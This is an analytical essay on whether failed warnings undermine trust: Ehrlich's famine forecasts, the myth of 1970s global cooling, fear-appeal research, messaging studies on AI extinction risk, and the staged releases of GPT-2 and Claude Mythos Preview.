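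Ehrlich ended his book by asking what would happen if he was wrong. He compared his case to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safe choice whether or not God exists. If population control proved unnecessary, he wrote, people would still be better fed, better housed and happier. This amounts to saying that population control has no downside, which under the cost-loss rule would justify it however small the danger.

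When an Indian minister suggested sterilising every man with three or more children, Ehrlich thought the United States should have pressed India to go ahead, and should have sent doctors, vehicles and helicopters to help. He called this "coercion in a good cause".

India ran a coercive sterilisation campaign during the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties. Officials denied some people their wages, housing or licences until they agreed to be sterilised, and police rounded up others. Doctors sterilised more than eight million people in the year to March 1977, when voters removed the government.

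China limited most urban couples to one child from around 1980 until 2015, and enforced the rule with fines, forced abortions and sterilisations. Song Jian, a missile scientist who helped design the policy, had learned about population models like the Club of Rome's while in Europe in 1978. Yet China's fertility rate had already fallen by more than half between 1970 and 1979. Taiwan's fertility rate also fell below replacement level in the 1980s, without any such limit.

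India had run an official birth control programme since 1951, and the sterilisation plan Ehrlich praised was an Indian idea, so he did not cause these policies. But he was a prominent advocate of the view, shared by many governments and aid donors, that the emergency justified acting without people's consent. Population control harmed millions of people who had not agreed to it, whereas the 1976 swine flu vaccine harmed several hundred who had volunteered. That harm is a better reason to distrust advocates of population control than a prediction that failed to come true on time.

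That record dominated the arguments about Ehrlich after his death. In late 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute to him. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, objected that anyone who calls him a "visionary" should describe the vision, including the helicopters. Bolt (2026), in *You Won't Believe Who a Top Science Journal Is Honoring*, attacked the tribute from the right. Rotter (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich, an Unapologetic, Zero Integrity, Anti-Human*, complained mainly that Ehrlich had never said "I was wrong. Thank God I was wrong." In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne had written that perhaps the worst flaw of *The Population Bomb* was that it was too optimistic.

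### Lists of failed predictions

Opponents of environmental policy often collect such failures. Capital Research Center's *Doom List* gives eleven "worst environmental prophecies" and cites the Simon–Ehrlich bet. It includes *The Limits to Growth* for predicting that growth could not continue indefinitely. The book did say roughly that, but it is too early to call that prediction a failure.

The Institute of Economic Affairs' *The fairy tale of the “finite planet”* includes some fair examples of failed predictions. It cites the scientist Harrison Brown, who estimated in 1970 that lead, zinc, tin, gold and silver would be gone before 1990, and the US Geological Survey, which said in 1974 that the country had ten years of natural gas left.

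Hedged statements are harder to score. Watts Up With That?'s *John ‘Halloween’ Holdren Remembered* (2026) revived a remark by Holdren, Ehrlich's partner in the bet and later President Barack Obama's science adviser. He had said it was "possible" that famines caused by carbon dioxide could kill as many as a billion people before 2020. If he meant a chance of one in a thousand, the absence of such famines hardly counts against him. But he gave no probability, and readers were bound to remember the figure of a billion deaths.

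A few of these predictions were never serious forecasts. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted a curve to past population growth and found that it reached infinity on that date, a Friday the 13th.

Deseret News (2026) compared *The Population Bomb* to "many books with catastrophic claims today". The comparison is a reasonable prompt to check those claims, but it is much weaker as evidence that they are false, because they mostly come from different people using different data.

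### The ice age that few scientists predicted

Critics often say that climate scientists in the 1970s predicted an ice age. A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) says that all of them believed one was coming. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) checked this in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* by searching journals from 1965 to 1979 for papers relevant to the climate of the coming decades or century.

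| Papers pointing to | Number | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooling** | 7 | 325 |
| **Neither, or unclear** | 20 | 424 |
| **Warming** | 44 | 2,043 |

The categories are broad, and the authors did the sorting themselves. A paper that estimated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide counted as a warming paper even if it made no forecast. But no reasonable sorting would turn seven papers into a consensus. In a separate 1977 survey, 24 leading climatologists as a group leaned towards slight warming.

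The charge had some basis. The Northern Hemisphere had cooled since the 1940s, and the climatologist Reid Bryson argued that dust from human activity was responsible. Magazines ran alarming stories after some severe winters. Newsweek's much-quoted 1975 article named four scientists but didn't quote any of them forecasting the climate.

In 2003 the former US energy secretary James Schlesinger quoted the National Science Board as saying in a 1972 report that the present warm period should be ending and leading into the next ice age. He left out the words "some 20,000 years from now" and the next sentence, in which the board said that human interference might already have put the climate on a different path. Senator James Inhofe repeated the shortened version in the Senate.

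Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that nobody could yet tell whether pollution would warm or cool the planet, and that a few degrees either way would be serious, so even he didn't predict an ice age. Ten years after the literature count, Kirtley (2018), in *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth*, was still answering people who repeated the ice-age story. Climate scientists could not have avoided this loss of credibility by being more careful, because most of them had never warned of an ice age.

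### Whether the ammunition worked

Support for environmental protection in the United States grew as the forecast dates passed, which suggests that the failed predictions did not discredit environmentalists in general. Congress had passed strong laws on air, water and endangered species between 1970 and 1973, before it was clear whether the famine forecasts would come true. In October 1990, the month Ehrlich paid Simon for their lost bet, both houses voted by large majorities to strengthen the Clean Air Act, and a Republican president signed the bill.

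Public opinion moved the same way. The share of Americans who told Gallup that the environment should come first, even at the risk of slower growth, rose from 61% in 1984 to 71% in 1990. It fell to 36% in 2011, after the financial crisis, and had risen to 65% by 2019. These swings follow the economy much more closely than they follow failed forecasts.

This doesn't rule out a cry-wolf effect. Support might have risen even further without the failures, and people could see smog and dirty rivers for themselves. If the failed forecasts did damage, it was most likely to population control, the cause Ehrlich cared about most. At a United Nations conference in 1984, the American government declared that population growth was in itself a neutral phenomenon, a view close to Simon's. Opposition to abortion and anger about forced sterilisation had also turned people against population programmes, so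 the failed famine forecast can't fully explain this shift.

The evidence on party division is also ambiguous. McCright, Xiao and Dunlap (2014) found that Republicans and Democrats held fairly similar views on environmental spending until the early 1990s and then moved sharply apart. Bailey and others were publicising the failed predictions at that time, but the Cold War was also ending and governments were starting to negotiate limits on carbon dioxide, which threatened much larger industries than earlier rules had. Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman (2008) linked more than nine in ten of the environmentally sceptical books they studied to conservative think tanks. This shows who was using the failed predictions, but the think tanks opposed regulation anyway and would probably have found other arguments.

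In *Apocalypse Now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970, 48 of which had already expired. They worried that such predictions damage trust in climate science, but they did not measure how the failures affected the public.

No experiment seems to have measured whether lists of failed predictions affect trust in climate scientists. A simple one would show some people such a list and others an unrelated text, then ask both groups how much they trust climate scientists. A better version would add a third group that sees the list with the misquotations corrected. Researchers have instead concentrated on whether frightening climate messages make people act.

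## What experiments show about frightening messages

The cry-wolf effect requires earlier false alarms, but a frightening message might put people off the first time they hear it. Someone told that AI could kill everyone may refuse to believe it, change the subject or get angry with the speaker. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat, and "boomerang effect" for what happens when such a message moves people in the opposite direction to the one intended.

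### Fear, helplessness and pressure

In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defensive reactions to frightening messages, according to *Appeal to fear in health care*. Some people stop paying attention, some become hostile to the person giving the message, and some forget the message or play down the threat.

The best-known explanation of when this happens is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. Suppose a homeowner gets a letter from the council saying that radon, a radioactive gas, may be seeping into her house. She first judges the threat by asking how harmful radon is (severity) and how likely it is to be in her house (susceptibility). If she thinks it is harmless, or a problem only elsewhere, she feels no fear and throws the letter away.

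If she believes the gas could give her lung cancer, she is frightened and asks whether a ventilation fan would remove it (response efficacy) and whether she could afford and install one (self-efficacy). If both answers are yes, she controls the danger by buying the fan. Otherwise she has no way to reduce the danger, so she controls her fear instead. She may stop thinking about radon, decide that the council is exaggerating, or resent it for writing to her. The model therefore predicts that a scarier letter makes people who can act more likely to act, and people who feel helpless more likely to dismiss the subject.

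People can also resist a message because it seems to threaten their freedom to choose. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that such a threat makes people want to restore that freedom, a motive he called reactance. They may want the forbidden option more, choose it on purpose, or think less of whoever tried to stop them. A smoker can react this way to "you must quit" even if he isn't frightened and knows how to quit.

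Researchers usually measure reactance just after people have read a message. They ask readers how much it seemed to pressure them or make a decision for them, and how irritated or angry it made them. They may also ask readers to write down their thoughts, and count the ones that criticise the message. But a reader who writes "this is nonsense" may have found the argument bad. In a better test, two groups read the same argument, worded forcefully for one and mildly for the other.

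The two theories overlap. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of stories meant to discourage heavy drinking, treats reactance as a way of controlling fear. But the theories suggest different remedies, because someone who feels helpless needs something useful to do, while someone who feels pushed needs more room to choose. If a warning about AI comes with a demand for a ban, the demand might provoke reactance even in people who accept the warning.

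### Evidence from health campaigns

Researchers have argued about fear appeals for decades. The CDC has favoured them, while some psychologists think they work only in rare cases, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one or none. On average, the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. A typical person who saw it therefore ended up closer to the recommended position than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

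The effect of frightening messages was 0.43 when they told people that they could carry out the advice or that the advice would work, and 0.21 when they did not. It was also 0.43 when the messages recommended something people do once, such as getting a vaccine, and 0.21 when they recommended something people have to keep doing. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages worked about as well as moderately frightening ones.

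Tannenbaum and colleagues found "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. That counts against the strongest version of Witte's theory, in which a threat without a remedy does harm. Frightening messages that offered no remedy still helped on average, though only about half as much as those that offered one.

The results varied much more than chance would explain, so some warnings may have failed despite the average. In a study of people with bulimia by Smalec and Klingle (2000), a warning without reassurance moved people 0.60 standard deviations the wrong way, while a warning with reassurance moved them 1.40 the right way. Each comparison involved only 22 people, so the negative result could easily be chance. Wong and Cappella (2009) had more than 270 people in each comparison. Their anti-smoking warnings had almost no effect without reassurance and an effect of 0.81 with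 it, which suggests that leaving out reassurance usually makes a warning ineffective rather than harmful.

Only one group of messages had a negative average, and at −0.11 it was too small to distinguish from zero. Those messages mentioned death and asked people to give up something they took pride in, such as the way they drive.

About 80% of the samples concerned health, and only 13 concerned the environment or society. Most experiments also measured what people thought or intended. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. The only study that checked whether people actually got vaccinated was about tetanus, and it found that adding a fear appeal made no difference.

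### Climate warnings

A person can get vaccinated against tetanus but can't stop climate change alone. The best-known evidence that climate warnings backfire comes from two small experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), they argued that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, which people defend by doubting the warning.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In the first, 97 Berkeley students read an article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Those who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they had agreed with statements such as "people get what they deserve". In the second, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences and then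 watched a video of children in danger. Those who had unscrambled sentences about justice prevailing became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

The students' result doesn't show that fear was to blame. One ending was frightening and the other offered a remedy, so Witte's model could explain the difference equally well. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) themselves called the original studies underpowered, meaning the samples were too small to be reliable, and proposed replications with 6,860 people. The result is a weak reason to tone down a warning unless a test of that size reproduces it.

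Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, ran a far larger trial, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly gave each person one of 11 messages or exercises, or a passage from a literary text for comparison. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. People then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share climate information on social media. Finally, they could work through up to eight tedious pages of numbers, and the researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page completed.

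The doom message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than anything else the researchers tried. It did not reduce average belief in climate change, although Feinberg and Willer's theory might suggest it would. It did reduce support for climate policies among people who started out sceptical or only moderately convinced. This looks like a real boomerang effect, but only in a minority, since average belief was about 86 out of 100. However, the researchers had to estimate people's starting beliefs because they had not measured them beforehand.

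People who saw the doom message also planted fewer trees, though fear may not have been the reason. Three other exercises, including writing a letter to a member of a future generation, reduced planting too. These four exercises took the longest, so people may have run out of patience, but adjusting for the time spent did not remove all the negative effects. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people may have thought planting a few trees was futile against so large a danger, which Witte would call low response efficacy.

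Later work also found that messages change people's opinions more easily than behaviour that costs them money. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited climate messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six strategies moved several attitudes by one to four percentage points, with little difference between political parties. None of the ten increased donations. In five smaller replications, Voelkel and colleagues found only limited evidence that three highly cited strategies persuaded people.

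Adding a hopeful remedy to a frightening message may not help much. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis* tested different ways of presenting a 2024 climate report subtitled "Perilous Times on Planet Earth". Wording that stressed what people could do brought modest gains among Democrats when presented in a journalistic format, but overall it had little effect on people's intentions or sense of control.

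### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics of AI safety advocates often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, even a warning that everyone believed could do damage.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A comparison group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

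The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's average ratings. The first two rows use a five-point scale and the others a ten-point scale.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI could cause existential harm** | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| **AI could cause present harms** | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| **Present harms are likely** | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
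| **Present harms would have a large impact** | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, the effects on existential harm remained statistically significant. So did the rise of 0.18 in concern about present harms, whereas distraction would have reduced that concern. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third study. People in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

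This is good evidence that extinction headlines don't make ordinary readers care less about bias or misinformation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the stronger claim that such worries usually go together. The rise in the first study fits that idea, but the later studies did not clearly confirm it.

In these ratings, people can worry about everything at once, but a parliament with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget cannot attend to everything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but notes that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

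The institutional version of the argument also needs better evidence than it usually gets. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps, including the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear. Even if the talk did increase investment, there would still need to be evidence that this took attention away from present harms.

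### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

An early test, *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, found that articles and videos could raise people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. It used ten surveys of 50 people each and counted any rise in a person's estimate as a success. Campaigners also want to know whether such messages lead people to act.

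*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey that compared 18 messages on six themes. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to increase public engagement with AI's risks. Each of the 1,063 Americans surveyed saw 15 random sets of four messages. From each set, they picked the message most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Forced choices separate messages better than ratings do, because people tend to rate everything highly.

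Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, mainly because of older people and Trump voters. Inequality and mental health did poorly, and extinction did worst. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This does not show that extinction warnings backfire. The method ranks messages, so one has to come last even if they all persuade people. The study had no comparison group that saw no message, and nobody had to sign anything. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people who worry about their jobs rarely connect that worry to politics and often think it's up to them to retrain. A message can therefore rank first and still produce little action.

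Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction did badly partly because people defend themselves against reminders of death. They admit they have no direct evidence of this for AI, and the health experiments give the idea little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from terror management theory, which the idea comes from, and found support for none of them. Messages that mentioned death still worked, although possibly less well at first. A simpler explanation is that many people thought extinction unlikely, as Hoes and Gilardi's participants did.

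If so, the ranking could change with people's estimates. By September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people outside the AI labs increasingly heard the warnings as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment. Some groups kept using the theme throughout, and in April 2026 they were recruiting online creators to spread the message that rogue AI could wipe out humanity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

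### Ng's objection to testing messages

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI investor, objects to this kind of research in a letter titled *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but he criticises organisations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He describes a large study by a British group he doesn't name. He says it found that extinction warnings had largely failed, while messages about warfare and the environment did better, and messages about job loss and harm to children motivated people to act.

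Ng considers all these subjects serious, but he worries that one-sided campaigns about them will produce bad laws. He compares the campaigns with the fear of nuclear power, which he says oil companies encouraged and which led to millions of deaths from air pollution. He suggests asking whether a group's position is consistent, or whether the group promotes whatever concern will sway the public at the time.

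According to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites, the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticised groups that tailored their wording to different audiences. One finding was that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

Testing messages can be defended as ordinary advocacy. Health agencies test anti-smoking advertisements, political parties test slogans, and researchers tested evacuation messages on Ukrainians during the war. A group that believes AI is dangerous has good reason to find out which explanation people understand. Noah Wilson, an advocate who tested a short explanation of superintelligence, says the aim is to build enough public pressure to counteract the commercial race, not to spread panic. Trippenbach and colleagues similarly argue that without public demand, the technology lobby will largely decide the policy.

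That reply is convincing about choosing words and which of several sincere concerns to mention first, but less convincing when the concern in the message is not the reason for the campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and children will lead to safety tests, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. They say so openly in their paper, but someone who sees only an advertisement about children would not know it. Ng's consistency test is fair here. A group passes if it would still want the proposed rules even if protecting children were their only benefit.

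Starting with nearer harms also risks credibility, because a forecast of job losses within two years can fail within two years, while a warning of eventual extinction can stay unresolved for decades. Trippenbach and colleagues mention two further risks: politicians might stop at narrow measures such as age limits for chatbots, or opponents might dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic.

### When the listener can do little

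Fear seems to help most when people can do one specific thing that works. A tornado warning tells people to go to the basement, and a vaccination campaign tells them where to get the injection. But a reader warned that AI could escape human control can sign a petition or write to a politician without easily being able to tell whether it will make any difference. In Witte's model, such a reader is likely to control the fear by deciding that the danger is far-fetched or by not thinking about it.

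Extinction headlines made readers in Hoes and Gilardi's study take the danger somewhat more seriously, and the doom message about climate change made people more willing to share information but not to do tedious work. The results so far suggest that frightening warnings about AI will probably produce more concern and conversation than effort or money, which is a milder problem than backfiring. Concern and conversation may still help a political campaign, which can succeed with a small number of committed people and mild agreement from many others.

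Advocates could ask people to do one specific thing once, such as calling a senator before a particular vote, and explain how it might affect the result. Tannenbaum and colleagues' findings support this advice, although they come mostly from comparing separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. Advocates would also have to be honest about the odds, because telling people that one phone call will keep them safe adds another promise that can fail.

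A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could independently vary how frightening an AI warning is and whether it offers a credible way to help, then count how many people act. None of the AI experiments described here did this, and they recorded people's answers soon after a single exposure. Ukraine's experience with air-raid alerts suggests that such answers poorly predict how people will respond to the hundredth warning.

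## Two AI models held back as dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI withheld a language model called GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it in full nine months later. In April 2026 OpenAI's rival Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview for the same reason. Critics of Anthropic's warning have cited the GPT-2 episode against it.

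### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages to predict the next word. The model could continue a given opening for a page or more. On familiar subjects, about half its attempts made sense, though it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. This was a big advance at the time. A former OpenAI intern recalled in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) searching an earlier system's output in 2016 for a single plausible sentence.

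In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. It therefore published only a small version, about 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. It called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish.

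Researchers disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. The digital rights group EFF thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching group fast.ai, made a case for release but left open whether OpenAI should have done so. *OpenAI*, an appeal for release in the online magazine The Gradient, mentioned mockery on Reddit and a flurry of coverage about research "too dangerous to release". The magazine also published a defence of the decision, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

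OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a model of the same type five times as large, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Cornell University researchers had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked some of GPT-2's better samples.

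OpenAI released the full model in November. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Another group of partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already public, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release it.

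### A precaution that people remember as a prediction

OpenAI listed things people might do with GPT-2, without saying how likely they were, and admitted that it might be overcautious. If it was warning of serious harm from GPT-2 itself, the warning was probably a false alarm, but it was not a failed forecast like Paul Ehrlich's, because OpenAI had not predicted a disaster.

People often remember OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement as stronger than it was. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes the words "too dangerous to release" to the company, but they don't appear in the announcement. The LessWrong post *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* reports that several people have asked whether AI safety advocates cried wolf about some earlier GPT model. Its author knew of nobody who had cried wolf.

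The cost-loss rule assumes that acting prevents the damage, but withholding a model that others can copy within months prevents very little. The engineer Chip Huyen made this point in 2019, according to The Decoder, but thought the staged release might set a useful precedent. OpenAI also said in August 2019 that malicious use of the latest version or worrying findings from its partners could change its plan. American health officials had failed to say what could change theirs in 1976.

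One of the harms on OpenAI's list, automated spam, did arrive later with other models. By 2026, volunteers who maintain free software were receiving a flood of worthless bug reports written by AI. This suggests that OpenAI was right to worry about machine-written text, but it doesn't suggest that holding back GPT-2 for nine months did any good.

### Anthropic's claim about hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

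Anthropic did not plan to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Under Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software first. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model early and reported, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. In Scientific American's *What is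 Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

A progress report that May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave figures for free software that Anthropic had scanned itself. The model had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as claimed. The model's false alarm ratio was therefore about 9% if any real flaw counts as a correct alarm, and about 38% if only serious flaws count.

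### Epoch AI's review

The research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026. The report treated finding a flaw and exploiting one as separate skills, since an attacker needs both.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of how well models exploit flaws into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on the older tests.

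Much of the jump came from four sets of tests. Anthropic had created one and supported the development of two others. The fourth belonged to the AI Security Institute, which also found a clear improvement. Anthropic's involvement doesn't make the tests unfair, but it would be better if the evidence for a company's warning depended less on tests the company had helped to build.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI pointed out that spending on the search had also risen sharply, so older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them on the search. The security startup AISLE reported that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. However, AISLE had given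 those models the relevant pieces of code, and recognising a flaw in an excerpt is easier than finding it in a whole program.

Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of free software, and reported four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves human reviewers time. Epoch AI did not consider the model's capabilities "just 'hype'".

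### The charge that the warning was marketing

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, summed up Anthropic's method as "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." He pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had all signed the GPT-2 announcement before helping found Anthropic, and that the company's valuation had jumped after the Mythos warning.

Security experts made milder versions of the complaint. Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the announcement was "a PR success, if nothing else", and that many of his colleagues thought the model was about what they had expected. In a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, Isaac Evans, who runs a security firm, called it "a real technical advance" but thought the official response went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effects. The computer scientist Cal Newport,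 in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, noted that GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known flaws researchers gave it in a 2024 study.

A warning can be good publicity and still be true. The developer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution was warranted in this case. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to doubt claims that only Anthropic can check, but a weaker reason to doubt results from a government laboratory. Anthropic might have attracted less suspicion if it had let the AI Security Institute announce the capability first. These two cases can't settle whether every such warning is promotion.

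Marcus also complained about timing. On 9 June, two months after the warning, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Only 18 days earlier, it had written that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models.

The release was consistent with the April warning, because Anthropic had said then that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards. Fable 5 passes requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, so the public did not get the ability Anthropic had warned about. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) said so in its headline. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, a version without some of the safeguards, only to vetted organisations.

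But Anthropic decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. It reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders had failed to find a general way around them in over 1,000 hours of trying, although the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The June decision would have been much easier to judge if Anthropic had said in April what result would count as good enough.

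### What makes a warning about a model checkable

Outsiders can check a warning about a particular model more easily than a general warning of extinction, because the model already exists. In April, Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted an expert who complained that Anthropic was praising a powerful model that others could not evaluate. The complaint had less force by June because there was a specific claim, access for outsiders, a date for reporting back, and a published review.

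| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimed ability** | Writing coherent text | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| **Outside access** | Four research organisations | About 50 organisations at first, and the AI Security Institute |
| **Promised report** | In six months; OpenAI published it in August 2019 | Within 90 days; Anthropic published an update after 45 |
| **Review** | By OpenAI, with findings from its partners | By the AI Security Institute and Epoch AI |
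| **Public release** | After nine months, in full | After two months, a similar model with safeguards |

Giving testers access is more useful when they are free to publish disappointing results, as curl's maintainers did. Most of Anthropic's partners had received free use of the model, and Epoch AI advised against treating them as fully neutral. Reviewers also need to know which version they are judging, as the confusion over GPT-5.5 showed.

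Anthropic could not describe unrepaired flaws without helping attackers, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its written description of the flaw. Once the flaw is repaired, Anthropic can publish the description, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the company had written it by April. People who warn of a danger can use this method to keep details secret without asking to be trusted indefinitely.

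These conditions help outsiders check what a model can do, but not how much damage it would do. Neither company gave a probability of serious harm or said what outcome would show that it had worried too much. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin looked back at an alarmed video he had made for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned about AI risk, and said he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated Mythos's abilities. That estimate is useful, but a probability given beforehand would have been easier to score.

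### Whether GPT-2 weakened the response in 2026

Officials responded strongly to Mythos Preview. Within about a week, German banks were consulting the authorities, and the Bank of England said testing of AI risks had intensified. By early May, the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that key people had refused to believe earlier warnings but believed this one.

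So there is no sign of a large cry-wolf effect among the officials and companies that mattered most. A smaller one is possible, since nobody knows how they would have responded if OpenAI had never withheld GPT-2. Marcus's article shows that critics use the episode as an argument, but it doesn't show that the episode changed anyone's mind. Evans, Swire and Newport raised doubts about recent models and practical effects, which they could have raised without GPT-2.

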